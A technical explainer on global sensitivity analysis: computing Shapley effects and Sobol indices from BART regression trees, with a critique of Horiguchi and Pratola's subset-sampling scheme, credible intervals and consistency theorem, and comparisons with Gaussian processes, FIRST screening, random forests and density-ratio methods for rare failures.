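A regression tree predicts an output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. *Assessing variable activity for Bayesian regression trees* (Horiguchi, Pratola and Santner, 2020) gives an example with two inputs between 0 and 1. The first question is whether X2 is below 0.7. If X2 is below 0.7, the next question is whether X1 is below 0.2. Otherwise, the next question is whether X1 is below 0.4. The answers divide the unit square into four boxes, and the tree predicts a constant in each.

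BART adds up many such trees, often 200. Its prior restricts each tree in two ways. First, it favours trees with few splits. In the default of Chipman and colleagues, a box produced by δ splits divides again with probability 0.95/(1 + δ)², so about 83% of trees drawn from the prior have two or three boxes. Second, the constants in the boxes have a normal prior with mean zero and a small variance. Chipman and McCulloch, in *Package 'BayesTree'*, call each tree a "weak learner", meaning that it contributes only a little to the total.

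The fitting algorithm starts with 200 trees and revises them one at a time:

1. Subtract the predictions of the other 199 trees from the observed outputs. The remainders, called residuals, are what this tree should explain.
2. Propose a change to the tree, such as a new split, and accept or reject it at random, with probabilities that depend on how well the changed tree fits the residuals and on the prior.
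3. Draw a new constant for each box from its normal posterior distribution.
4. After revising all the trees, draw a new value for the noise variance and start again.

The prior's effect is easiest to see in step 3. Suppose a box contains m residuals with average r̄, the noise variance is σ² and the prior variance of the constant is τ². The new constant is then, on average,

[mτ² / (mτ² + σ²)] × r̄

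With m = 10, σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.01, this is 9% of r̄, so one tree removes only a small part of the remaining error, leaving the rest for the other trees to fit.

The analyst discards the early cycles and keeps the sum of trees from each later cycle as a posterior draw. The model has a separate term for noise, which avoids the bias that noisy outputs cause in the sampling estimators.

A step function with enough steps can closely approximate a smooth function. For f = X1, with X1 uniform between 0 and 1, the best approximation with k equal steps captures a fraction 1 − 1/k² of the variance, which is 75% with two steps and 99% with ten. Trees that split X1 at different points combine to produce these steps. Interactions are harder to capture because adding trees together creates no new ones, so an interaction between three inputs can enter a posterior draw only through a tree that splits on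 all three.

### Why not count the splits?

BART users have usually measured importance by counting how often the trees split on each input. The count costs almost nothing, but it can give the wrong ranking. Horiguchi and colleagues fitted BART to data from

f = (X1 − 0.5)(X2 − 0.5) + 0.5(X3 − 0.5)

with independent inputs, uniform between 0 and 1. X3 accounts for three quarters of the variance and the interaction between X1 and X2 for the rest, so the Shapley effects are 1/8, 1/8 and 3/4. Over 1,000 posterior draws, the trees split on X1 and X2 more often than on X3.

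Horiguchi and colleagues also proved that the number of different split points on an input equals the number of jumps in the best prediction of the output from that input alone. The first-order Sobol index uses the variance of that prediction, whereas the count gives small and large jumps equal weight.

### Explained variance from boxes

The exact formula for c(A) uses only the positions of the boxes and their constants. Number all the boxes in all the trees, and let μ_k be the constant in box k. A posterior draw is then

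f(x) = the sum, over all boxes k, of μ_k × (1 if x is in box k, otherwise 0)

Let p_k(A) be the probability that the inputs in A fall within the sides of box k. For independent inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1, it is the product of the side lengths of the box along those inputs. To find the best guess from the inputs in A, average each term over the other inputs. Independence makes this average the same wherever X_A falls within the box's sides, so each box contributes

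w_k = μ_k × p_k(all inputs outside A)

if X_A is within its sides, and zero otherwise. The best guess is therefore a step function too. Its variance is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of its terms:

c(A) = the sum, over all pairs of boxes k and l, of w_k × w_l × [p_kl(A) − p_k(A) × p_l(A)]

Here p_kl(A) is the probability that the inputs in A fall within the sides of both boxes. For uniform inputs, this is the product of the overlap lengths. The sum also pairs each box with itself.

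Take a function of two independent uniform inputs that equals 1 when both exceed 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Only one box has a non-zero constant, and its sides have length 1/2. For A = {1}, the weight w is 1 × 1/2 and the bracket is 1/2 − 1/4, so

c({1}) = (1/2)² × 1/4 = 1/16

By symmetry, c({2}) is also 1/16. For both inputs together, w = 1 and the bracket is 1/4 − 1/16, so the output variance is 3/16. Each first-order index is therefore 1/3, each total index is 2/3 and each Shapley effect is 1/2.

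Adding a second tree brings in the overlaps. Suppose it predicts 1 when X1 exceeds 0.75 and 0 otherwise. For A = {1}, the weights of the two boxes are 1/2 and 1. Their sides along X1 run from 0.5 to 1 and from 0.75 to 1, which overlap over a length of 1/4, so the bracket for the pair is 1/4 − 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Then

c({1}) = 1/4 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/16 + 2 × (1/2 × 1 × 1/8) = 3/8

The second tree doesn't split on X2, so its box covers the whole range of X2. Every bracket that involves that box is therefore zero for A = {2}, which leaves c({2}) at 1/16. The output variance is 1/2, and the Shapley effects are 13/16 for X1 and 3/16 for X2.

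The same cancellation reduces computation. When calculating c(A), we can skip any box whose path through the tree contains no split on an input in A. Horiguchi and colleagues give an example with four trees, each with two boxes and a split on a different input. Calculating the four first-order indices there takes 16 terms instead of 256.

Horiguchi and colleagues state their condition as uncorrelated inputs, but averaging over the other inputs requires full independence. The inputs don't have to be uniformly distributed. For any independent inputs, the probability that an input falls within a side of a leaf's box replaces the length of that side.

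### One random set per draw

The formula gives c(A) for one set and one posterior draw. With 50 inputs and 1,000 draws, computing it for every set and draw would take about 10^18 calculations.

Horiguchi and Pratola replace the full sum with a random sample. For each posterior draw and each input j, they choose m random sets of the other inputs, calculate how much j adds to the explained variance c of each set, and average the m gains. This takes 2m values of c for each input and draw. They use m = 1, so 50 inputs and 1,000 draws take 100,000 values of c. The mean of the draws' averages estimates the effect, and the middle 95% of them is the credible interval, which is meant to contain the true effect with 95% posterior probability.

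Two of their claims about this estimator are wrong, one about how they choose the random sets and the other about the width of the interval.

### The printed scheme estimates the Banzhaf value

In the accepted paper, Horiguchi and Pratola build each random set by including every other input with probability 0.5. They state that this gives a set P a probability of |P|! (d − |P| − 1)! / d!, which is its Shapley weight, but independent coin flips give all 2^(d−1) sets the same probability. The two sets of weights for X3 in the example function f = 2X1 + X2 + X2X3 + X1X2X3 are as follows.

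| Inputs already known | Gain of X3 | Shapley weight | Probability under coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| X1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| X2 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| X1 and X2 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Weighted average | | 5/6 | 3/4 |

The average under equal weights is the Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf used in 1965 to measure voting power. It satisfies all of Shapley's four axioms except efficiency. In the example, the three Banzhaf values are 4.25, 1.75 and 0.75, which sum to 6.75, while the output variance is 7.

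The missing quarter comes from the triple interaction. An input receives an interaction's variance component only if all the other inputs in that interaction are already known. For an interaction of k inputs, the probability of this is 1/k under Shapley's weights but 1/2^(k−1) under coin flips.

| Inputs in the interaction | Shapley credit for each | Banzhaf credit for each | Total Banzhaf credit |
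|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 5/16 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/512 | 5/256 |

When the inputs are independent, the Banzhaf value equals the Shapley effect if no interaction involves more than two inputs. With larger interactions, the Banzhaf value can be lower, but by at most half the amount by which the midpoint of the first-order and total Sobol indices exceeds the Shapley effect. The difference is negligible if these midpoints sum to nearly 1 across inputs.

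The two rules can give different results when inputs are correlated, even if the model has no interactions. Suppose f = X1, and X2 and X3 are exact copies of X1. Each input adds something only if it joins first, so each has a Shapley effect of 1/3 but a Banzhaf share of 1/4. With ten identical inputs, the figures are 1/10 and 1/512. The difference matters because Horiguchi and Pratola recommend random sets mainly for inputs that may be correlated. For independent inputs, they suggest that an analyst could take the midpoint.

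The error seems to have entered during revision. In *Estimating Shapley effects for moderate-to-large input dimensions*, Horiguchi and Pratola (2023) described the coin-flip scheme as permutation-based but correctly gave every set the probability 2^(1−d). In a later preprint, they contrasted the scheme with permutation methods and kept the equal probabilities. In the accepted version, they still used coin flips but gave the sets Shapley's weights and described the scheme as equivalent to drawing random orders.

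Their experiments may have used the right weights, if the code draws random orders of the inputs instead of flipping a coin for each one. The code is part of OpenBT, Pratola's open-source software for Bayesian trees. The published documentation doesn't show which method the code uses, because OpenBT's *Examples* cover split counts and Sobol indices but no Shapley function.

The reported results can't settle it either. Two of the four test functions have no interactions above pairs, so both schemes have the same target. The other two have interactions of up to five inputs, but these account for little of the variance. For the most important input of the g-function, the Shapley effect is 0.482 and the Banzhaf share is 0.481. For the Bratley function, a sum of products of up to five inputs, the difference is also about 0.001.

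A better test would be a function with only a triple interaction, such as (X1 − 0.5)(X2 − 0.5)(X3 − 0.5) with independent uniform inputs. With enough data for a good fit, the estimates should approach 1/3 for each input under the correct weights and 1/4 under the printed ones.

The correction is to draw q uniformly between 0 and 1, then include each of the other inputs independently with probability q. The probability of a particular set of size s is then the average of q^s (1 − q)^(d−1−s) over q, which equals the Shapley weight, s! (d − s − 1)! / d!. The printed scheme fixes q at 0.5, which makes very small and very large sets too rare.

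Using one random order of all the inputs for each posterior draw would be even better. It needs half as many values of c, and the gains sum to the draw's output variance, which isn't generally true when each input has its own random set.

### One set per draw widens the interval

Horiguchi and Pratola also argue that m = 1 is enough because the extra variability from the random sets shrinks to zero as the number of posterior draws grows. They cite Donsker's theorem, which describes how the distribution of a growing sample approaches the distribution it was drawn from. With the correct weights, their conclusion is right for the mean, because the expected value of each random gain is the exact effect for its draw, so the errors average out.

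The interval is different, because it depends on the spread of the individual values. A sample of exact effects and a sample of one-set gains come from different distributions. More draws describe each distribution more precisely, but they don't make the second as narrow as the first. The variance of the reported values is

(variance of the exact effect across draws) + (average variance of the gain across random sets) / m

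The first term is the posterior uncertainty that the interval should express. The second doesn't depend on the number of draws.

Suppose there is so much data that every posterior draw is exactly the earlier function, which equals 1 when both inputs exceed 0.5. The Shapley effect of X1 is then 1/2 in every draw, so its interval should have no width. But X1 gains 1/3 of the variance if it joins first and 2/3 if it joins second. With one random ordering per draw, about half of the reported values are therefore 1/3 and the rest 2/3, and the 95% interval runs from 1/3 to 2/3 however many draws there are. Averaging over m = 25 orderings per draw reduces the standard deviation of the reported values from 1/6 to 1/30.

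In their preprint, Horiguchi and Pratola wrote that the intervals were "likely inflated" by the random subsets. They dropped this caution from the accepted version and concluded that the errors were negligible, because in a simulation BART's intervals for inactive inputs were narrower than those from a Gaussian process with sampled worths. But adding an inactive input to any set barely changes the set's worth, so the random subsets hardly widen that input's interval. They widen the intervals of active inputs that interact. With independent inputs, every gain from adding an input lies between its first-order and total indices, so the extra spread can be large only if these indices are far apart.

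The 2023 preprint gave an alternative interval for independent inputs, centred on the estimated effect, with length equal to the average of the lengths of the two Sobol intervals. The reasoning was that the Shapley effect lies between the two indices, so the length of its interval should lie between theirs, but this doesn't follow. For example, if a function of two inputs is symmetric, each Shapley effect is 1/2 however strong the interaction is. Uncertainty about the strength of the interaction can then give both Sobol indices wide intervals, even though the Shapley effect is known exactly.

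Two independent random sets per posterior draw would be enough to estimate the posterior variance of the exact effect. Given a draw, the two gains are independent and have the same expected value, so their covariance across draws equals that variance. Pick-and-freeze also uses a covariance of this kind to estimate c(A).

With independent inputs, random sets are often unnecessary. A variance component V_B can be non-zero only if at least one tree splits on every input in B. A tree with three boxes splits on at most two inputs, so it contributes to at most three components. A draw of 200 such trees therefore has at most 600 non-zero components, however many inputs there are. The box formula gives each component exactly, and dividing each one equally among its inputs gives exact Shapley effects. The number of components grows quickly with tree depth, but BART's prior makes deep trees rare.

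### The consistency theorem

Horiguchi and Pratola prove that, as the number of observations n grows, the posterior distribution of each Shapley effect concentrates around its true value. The theorem builds on a result by Jeong and Ročková (2023) for BART's predictions. It concerns amounts of variance, before division by Var f. Suppose s of the d inputs are active. The posterior probability that an effect is wrong by more than a constant times ε_n then tends to zero, where

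ε_n = √(s log d / n) + (λs)^(s/(2α+s)) × (R log n / n)^(α/(2α+s))

The true function may have jumps, but it must be continuous within each of R boxes. The number λ limits how quickly it changes inside a box. The number α, between 0 and 1, is an average of the function's smoothness along the active inputs and must be the same in every box.

Inactive inputs have little effect, because d appears only inside a logarithm. Increasing d from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the first term by 1.7. Active inputs have a much larger effect. For α = 1, the exponent in the second term is 1/3 with one active input and 1/7 with five. If we ignore the logarithm, halving that term takes 8 times as many observations with one active input and 128 times as many with five.

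The other assumptions are that:

- the true function is bounded, and the noise is Gaussian with a variance that is neither close to zero nor very large;
- the possible split points are dense enough to approximate the function's boxes, but not too numerous;
- the prior on which inputs the trees split on favours using only a few of them;
- the priors on the box constants and the noise variance exclude values outside a fixed range.

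Horiguchi and Pratola didn't use the sparsity prior in their experiments, so they tested a slightly different model from the one in the theorem. The last assumption also excludes BART's usual normal prior on the constants. A second version of the theorem permits normal priors, but it treats the observed input points as the whole input distribution, and its rate is slower by a factor of √(log n).

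The proof has to show that a small error in the function causes only a small error in its effects. If two functions f and f0 stay between −C and C, then so do their best guesses from A. For any two numbers a and b in that range, a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) is at most 2C|a − b| in size. Explained variance is the mean square of the best guess minus the square of the overall mean. Applying the inequality to both parts gives

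|c(A) for f − c(A) for f0| ≤ 4C × (root mean square difference between f and f0)

A Shapley effect is a weighted average of gains, and each gain is a difference of two explained variances. The error in the effect is therefore at most 8C times the root mean square difference, for any number of inputs.

For total indices, Horiguchi and Pratola get a constant that grows exponentially with d. They write the total index as the sum of all variance components that include the input, and each component as an alternating sum of explained variances. Then they add up the largest possible error in every term. The number of terms is

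2 × 3^(d−1) − 2^(d−1)

which is 14 for three inputs and 38,854 for ten.

This growth comes from the method of proof. Before division by Var f, the long sum for the total index reduces to Var f − c(all inputs except j). This is a difference of two explained variances, like a single gain, so the constant 8C applies to it as well. Horiguchi and colleagues had already used this shorter formula in 2020 to calculate total indices. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that total indices are harder to learn than Shapley effects.

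The theorem applies to the exact effects of each posterior draw. The values that Horiguchi and Pratola report, which use one random set per draw, don't concentrate around the true effect if the input interacts with other inputs. In the example above, they stay at 1/3 and 2/3 regardless of the number of observations.

### A test with correlated inputs

The consistency theorem allows correlated inputs, and Horiguchi and Pratola tested one such case, f = X1 + X2 + X3 with Gaussian inputs of mean 0 and variances 1, 1 and 4. X2 and X3 had correlation ρ, and X1 was independent of both. For each of five values of ρ, they generated 1,000 observations with noise whose standard deviation was a tenth of the function's. Owen and Prieur's formula gives the true Shapley effects.

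| Correlation ρ | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.417 | 0.173 | 0.410 |
| −0.5 | 0.250 | 0.094 | 0.656 |
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.297 | 0.578 |
| 0.9 | 0.104 | 0.418 | 0.478 |

They fitted BART and Bayesian multivariate adaptive regression splines, which sum products of hinge functions instead of trees. They then ran Song and colleagues' algorithm on each fitted model, with all six orders of the inputs, 100 outer draws and three inner draws. Over five repetitions, the estimates from both surrogates were close to the true effects at every correlation, and neither was consistently better.

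The test shows that BART can learn a function from correlated data well enough to give the right effects. It is an easy case, though, with three inputs, little noise and no interactions. It also used Song and colleagues' algorithm in place of the box formula and the random sets. The theorem doesn't apply to this test, because it requires inputs between 0 and 1 and Gaussian inputs are unbounded.

The box formula fails for correlated inputs when we average over the unknown ones. Suppose f equals 1 when X1 exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. X1 and X2 are each uniform between 0 and 1, and they fall in the same half of that range 80% of the time. The expected output is 0.8 if X2 is above 0.5 and 0.2 otherwise. X2 therefore explains 0.09 of the output variance of 0.25, and its normalized Shapley effect is 0.18. But the trees don't need to split on X2, so every box covers its whole range. The bracket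 in the formula is then 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, so the formula gives X2 an effect of zero.

Horiguchi and Pratola suggest that it might be possible to replace the volume of each box with the proportion of observations that fall in it. This would correct the output variance but not c(A). In the example, all observations fall within the box's range for X2, so the bracket is still zero. The formula also needs the probability that X1 exceeds 0.5 given the value of X2. The fitted trees don't contain this probability, so it has to come from a separate model of the input distribution. Horiguchi and Pratola also suggest a tree-based estimate of the inputs' joint density, which could serve as that model, but they leave it for future work. For now, an analyst with correlated inputs has to draw points from the conditional distributions and evaluate the trees there, which brings back the sampling error that the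 box formula removes.

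## Many inputs

Shapley effects become harder to estimate as the number of inputs d grows. The best-known obstacle is the number of subsets. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, but 200 inputs have about 10^60, too many to estimate the variance that each explains. Sampling m random orders of the inputs avoids this problem and adds a standard error of at most 1/(2√m) to each estimate, for any d. But the effects sum to 1, so with 500 inputs the average effect is 0.002. An error of 0.005, which would hardly matter with five inputs, would hide most of the effects.

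Fitting the surrogate also gets harder with more inputs, because it usually requires more observations. With 50 observations per input, going from 5 inputs to 200 raises the number of observations, n, from 250 to 10,000. The work of fitting a Gaussian process grows as n³, so it increases 64,000-fold.

A surrogate can give small spurious shares of the variance to inactive inputs, even if it fits quickly and its effects are computed exactly. If 5 of 200 inputs are active and each of the other 195 gets a share of 0.002, the inactive inputs together take 0.39 of the total variance away from the active ones. This can happen even when the inputs are independent, so it is separate from the credit that unused inputs get by definition when they are correlated with active ones.

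### Gaussian processes and BART compared

Horiguchi and Pratola compared the two surrogates on the Friedman function, the g-function, the Bratley function and the Morris function, which combines the inputs and their pairwise products. Each function had 5 active inputs out of a total of 5, 50 or 200 independent inputs. There were 50 observations per input, and the noise variance was one quarter of the function's variance.

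For BART, they computed c(A) exactly from the boxes of 1,000 posterior draws. For the Gaussian process, they applied Song and colleagues' algorithm to the posterior mean, with three inner draws and one outer draw. They used 100,000 random orders for 5 inputs but only 3,000 for 50 inputs, to avoid numerical overflow. With 200 inputs, the fitted Gaussian process files were too large to load, so the Gaussian process results stop at 50 inputs.

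The Gaussian process estimated the large effects better. Horiguchi and Pratola suggest that this is because all four functions are continuously differentiable, which suits a Gaussian process. Three of them are, but the g-function contains |4X_k − 2|, which is not differentiable at X_k = 0.5.

The Gaussian process did worse on the inactive inputs. All of their intervals extended below zero, even though a Shapley effect can't be negative. For the g-function with 50 inputs, the intervals for many inactive inputs lay above the interval for X5, an active input with a true effect of 0.062. The BART intervals never included negative values, and the ones for inactive inputs stayed close to zero.

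Horiguchi and Pratola attribute the wide intervals to how they computed c(A), not to the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process intervals cover only the sampling error in the effects of one fixed function. The BART intervals also include uncertainty about the function itself, so they should have been wider, but they were narrower for inactive inputs.

The arithmetic supports this explanation. Suppose f is a sum of five equally important Gaussian inputs. A variance estimated from three inner outputs then has a standard deviation equal to the true variance. In each order, an inactive input's gain is the difference between two such estimates, made from separate draws but with the same true value. Averaging over 3,000 orders leaves a standard error of about 0.016, or an interval of about ±0.03 around zero. With 100,000 orders the interval would be ±0.005, so cutting the number of orders made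 the intervals for 50 inputs almost six times as wide. If c(A) were computed exactly, an input that no tree splits on would gain exactly zero in every order.

Sampling error is probably only part of the explanation. X5's estimate must have been close to zero for many inactive inputs to rank above it, so the fitted Gaussian process may also have understated its influence. The experiment changed both the surrogate and the method of computing c(A), so it can't separate these causes. A better control would run Song and colleagues' algorithm on the fitted trees as well, or use closed forms for the Gaussian process. With independent inputs, the quadratic-time recursion would also remove the sampling error, though not the computation needed for fitting.

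BART's intervals contained the true effects for the Friedman and Morris functions, often near the centre. For the g-function, they missed some true effects with 5 inputs but did better with 200. This improvement probably came from the extra data, since the number of observations rose from 250 to 10,000 while the number of active inputs stayed at 5. Because the design used 50 observations per input, it can't show how accuracy changes with the number of inputs alone.

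BART did worst on the Bratley function. With 5 inputs, Horiguchi and Pratola tried three remedies: 300 trees instead of 200, a prior that permits deeper trees, and more observations. Only more observations brought the estimates closer to the true effects.

### 250 active inputs among 500

Horiguchi and Pratola also fitted BART to a Morris function with 250 active inputs among 500, using 25,000 observations and 300 posterior draws. The intervals for the active inputs were centred on the true effect, 1/250 = 0.004, and those for the inactive inputs on zero. Horiguchi and Pratola could not compute Gaussian process estimates at this size.

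The result shows that the method can run with 500 inputs, but the function is an easy one. Horiguchi and Pratola define it for d active inputs as

f = α × (the sum of all X_i) + β × (the sum of X_iX_j over all pairs)

with α = √12 − 6√(0.1(d − 1)) and β = 12/√(10(d − 1)). The inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If we write each input as 1/2 + U_i, the function becomes, apart from a constant,

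√12 × (the sum of all U_i) + β × (the sum of U_iU_j over all pairs)

Each U_i has variance 1/12, so each input contributes a variance of 1 on its own. Each pair contributes β²/144 = 1/(10(d − 1)), so the d(d − 1)/2 pairs together contribute d/20. The total variance is therefore 1.05d, and interactions make up less than 5% of it however many inputs there are.

For d = 250, each active input has a first-order index of 0.0038, a Shapley effect of 0.0040 and a total index of 0.0042. These values are so close that estimates that confused the three would look just as good. Because all the active inputs have equal effects, the test also didn't require BART to rank them or find a weak input among strong ones. An ordinary linear regression would find the active inputs too. If the noise variance were a quarter of the function's variance, as in the smaller tests, each active input's estimated slope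 would be about 18 standard errors from zero.

The test also can't reveal the flaw in the printed subset-sampling scheme, because the function has no interactions above pairs.

### Running times

Horiguchi and Pratola timed BART on a laptop, using 500 observations and 3 to 10 inputs. Training time stayed roughly constant as they added inputs, but they write that the time to compute the effects "appears to grow faster than quadratic" in the number of inputs. From this they conclude that their approach scales better than sampling c(A), which they expect to take at least quadratic time.

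The conclusion doesn't follow from that statement, because if the time for exact c(A) grows faster than quadratically, it could grow faster than the time for sampling. "Faster" is probably a slip for "slower". They divided the running time by d² to get an upper bound on its growth, which works only if the time grows no faster than d².

The algorithm also suggests slower growth. Each posterior draw requires 2d values of c, and each value is a sum over pairs of boxes. The number of boxes depends on the trees, not directly on d. The total time grows in proportion to d if the program multiplies side lengths only for the inputs that a box splits on, and as d² if it goes through every input in the set. But timings for 3 to 10 inputs are weak evidence about the time needed for 500.

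More observations add little computing time. With 3 inputs, training time grew slightly faster than √n, where n is the number of observations. The time to compute the effects hardly changed, because that step uses the trees and not the data.

### Screening before computing effects

Another approach is to discard inactive inputs first and compute Shapley effects only for the rest. Huang and Joseph (2024), in *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices*, developed a screening method called FIRST that works directly on noisy data, without a surrogate. It has two stages:

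1. Forward selection starts with no inputs and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the estimated explained variance. It stops when no input increases it.
2. Backward elimination estimates the total index of each selected input, drops those with an estimate of zero, and repeats until all the remaining estimates are positive.

FIRST estimates these quantities from the outputs of neighbouring observations, as Broto and colleagues do, but it also corrects for noise. Two observations that are close in every selected input should have nearly the same noise-free output, so FIRST uses the difference between their outputs to measure the noise variance and subtracts it from the estimates. It runs forward selection beforehand because, with hundreds of inputs, no two observations are close in all of them.

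FIRST-SHAP then estimates the Shapley effects of the selected inputs and assigns zero to the effects of the others. If five inputs are selected, this requires 31 worths, regardless of how many inputs there were originally. Huang and Joseph's 2025 R package includes FIRST-SHAP as an option.

Huang and Joseph tested the screening on 1,000 observations with up to 1,000 inputs. Adjacent inputs in the list had correlation ρ, and inputs farther apart were less correlated. The table gives the share of 100 runs in which FIRST selected exactly the five active inputs of a modified Friedman function.

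| Inputs | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | Average time at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 5 seconds |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 58% | 8 seconds |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 62% | 21 seconds |
| 500 | 99% | 100% | 60% | 84 seconds |
| 1,000 | 99% | 100% | 58% | 361 seconds |

The number of observations was fixed, so this test does isolate the effect of d. Accuracy barely depended on d and depended much more on correlation. For the Ishigami function, FIRST selected the three active inputs in every run, though the noise was mild, with a variance of 1 against about 13.8 for the function itself.

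Forward selection can miss inputs that matter only jointly. For √2 · X1X2 with independent inputs of mean 0, neither input explains any of the variance alone, so the search can stop without adding either. X3 in the Ishigami function also explains none of the variance alone, but FIRST finds it because X1 explains some, and X3 becomes useful once X1 is on the list. Cho and Joseph state that their own forward search requires some missing active input to bring a clear gain, larger than that of any inactive input, until the list is complete.

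As a shortcut, the R package drops a candidate from the current pass as soon as it fails to improve the explained variance, so an input like X3 may drop out before X1 enters. The package runs two passes by default, so it tries such inputs again.

If the inputs are independent, removing inactive ones leaves the Shapley effects of the others unchanged. If they are correlated, removing inactive inputs changes the quantity being estimated, because the credit they shared with active inputs goes back to the active ones. Huang and Joseph intend this, because they think an input's importance should not depend on inactive inputs that happen to be in the dataset. FIRST-SHAP is therefore unsuitable for estimating the Shapley effects of the full list of inputs.

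Errors in FIRST-SHAP's shortlist of inputs also carry over to its estimates. In Cho and Joseph's Friedman test, with 100 observations and a correlation of 0.9, those estimates varied widely and often assigned importance to unused inputs that were correlated with X1 and X2. With 100 inputs, the screening step of their PRIME method selected exactly the active inputs more often than FIRST did under each of three correlation patterns.

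Huang and Joseph applied FIRST to 215 meat samples with 100 spectroscopy measurements each. It typically kept four measurements, and between two and six in the middle 60% of repeated splits. A random forest trained on only the selected measurements had a median test error 7% lower than one trained on all 100. This supports using FIRST to choose inputs for prediction, but not necessarily to identify causes or unique sources of information.

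### Random forests

SHAFF, a method by Clément Bénard and colleagues, estimates Shapley effects from a single random forest, which averages many decision trees, each fitted to a random resample of the data. Monteiro and colleagues describe it as combining a more efficient way of sampling subsets of inputs with projected forests. SHAFF favours subsets whose inputs often occur together in the trees, since these are likely to matter.

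Projecting a forest onto a set A of inputs avoids fitting a new forest. When a tree splits on an input outside A, the prediction follows both branches. The projected tree then averages the outputs of the training observations that fall in every box reached. Because these are real observations, the average reflects correlations between the inputs, and the analyst doesn't need to know the input distribution.

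This works only if the trees split on the correlated inputs. If no tree splits on X2, projecting the forest onto X2 gives the same prediction everywhere, so X2's estimated effect is zero however closely X2 is related to X1. The same happens with BART's box formula. Random forests reduce this problem by considering only a random selection of inputs at each split, which forces some splits on X2. The estimates for correlated inputs therefore depend on how many inputs the forest considers at each split.

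### Grouping inputs

An analyst can also treat a group of inputs as one, as van de Wiel and colleagues did with genes. Putting 200 inputs into ten groups reduces the number of intermediate sets to 1,022. This suits strongly correlated inputs, whose separate shares mean little, but the results depend on how the analyst chooses the groups.

A group's effect is generally not the sum of its members' effects. In the running example f = 2X1 + X2 + X2X3 + X1X2X3, the variances credited to X2 and X3 sum to 16/6, or about 2.67. If we treat them as one input, the group adds 2 to the explained variance when it joins before X1 and 3 when it joins after, for an average of 2.5. The total falls because the triple interaction's variance is split equally between X1 and the group, instead of three ways.

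Grouping inputs can still give exact individual effects if the groups are independent of each other and the function has no interactions between them. An input's gain then depends only on the members of its own group, so the analyst can divide each group's variance separately. For 200 inputs in 20 groups of ten, this requires evaluating 20 × 1,024 = 20,480 sets of inputs. Monteiro and colleagues cite work that uses this for linear functions of Gaussian inputs with a block-diagonal covariance matrix. With real data, estimated correlations between groups are almost never exactly zero, so the analyst must decide which ones to ignore.

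### Failure probabilities with 30 correlated inputs

Monteiro and colleagues study rare failures, using a failure indicator as the output. Existing estimators for this case typically handle fewer than ten inputs because they rely on nearest neighbours.

Their method compares the distribution of inputs among failures with their usual distribution. Let p be the failure probability, and let R_A be the ratio of the density of X_A among failures to its ordinary density. By Bayes' rule, the probability of failure given X_A is p × R_A. The share of variance explained by A is therefore

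c(A) / Var f = [p / (1 − p)] × (the average of R_A over the failures − 1)

Suppose the system fails when X1, which is uniform between 0 and 1, exceeds 0.999. Then p = 0.001, and the density of X1 among failures is 1,000 times its ordinary density. The formula gives (0.001/0.999) × 999 = 1, so X1 explains all the variance in whether the system fails. An input independent of X1 has the same distribution among failures as elsewhere, so its ratio is 1 and its share is zero.

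The method needs only a set of failure points, which an analyst may already have from estimating p, and no further model runs. It uses half of the points to fit the density and the other half to average the ratio, then combines the results over random orders. At p = 0.001, plain random sampling would take about 5 million runs to produce 5,000 failures, so in practice the points come from methods that concentrate the runs near failure.

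In their main test, Monteiro and colleagues compared three density estimators on a linear function of 30 correlated Gaussian inputs, with p about 0.001, 5,000 failure points and 100 random orders. A Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of five Gaussian distributions, was the most accurate overall and took 1 hour 26 minutes. Kernel density estimation took 56 minutes but had very wide intervals. Normalizing flows, neural networks that model densities, took over 26 hours and had trouble estimating the largest effects. In repeated trials with new failure points, the mixture's estimates were close to the reference values for all but one input.

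The method allows correlated inputs, but it assumes that the analyst knows their joint density, which a dataset of observed cases doesn't supply. It also assumes that the analyst can work out the density for any subset of the inputs, which is simple for Gaussian inputs and can be hard for others.

The reported intervals also leave out an important error, the bias from a poorly fitted density, because they only bound the distance between an estimate and its own expected value. They can be wide too. With 100 orders, the 95% bound is 0.136 times the range of an input's estimated gains. The average effect among 30 inputs is 0.033, so the bound is larger than the average effect unless that range is below about a quarter.

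The second test, a wildfire model with ten inputs, shows the limits of this check. Wind speed and fuel moisture again had a correlation of −0.8, and failure meant a fire spreading faster than 60 cm per second. With 5,400 failure points and 200 orders, all three density estimators gave similar effects, all below the reference values. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that the estimators made the same mistake on a complicated input distribution, or that the sample of orders was unsuitable. All three used the same 200 orders, so their agreement can't rule out either cause. If the worths were exact, 200 orders would add a standard error of at most 0.035, so any larger shortfall would point to the densities.
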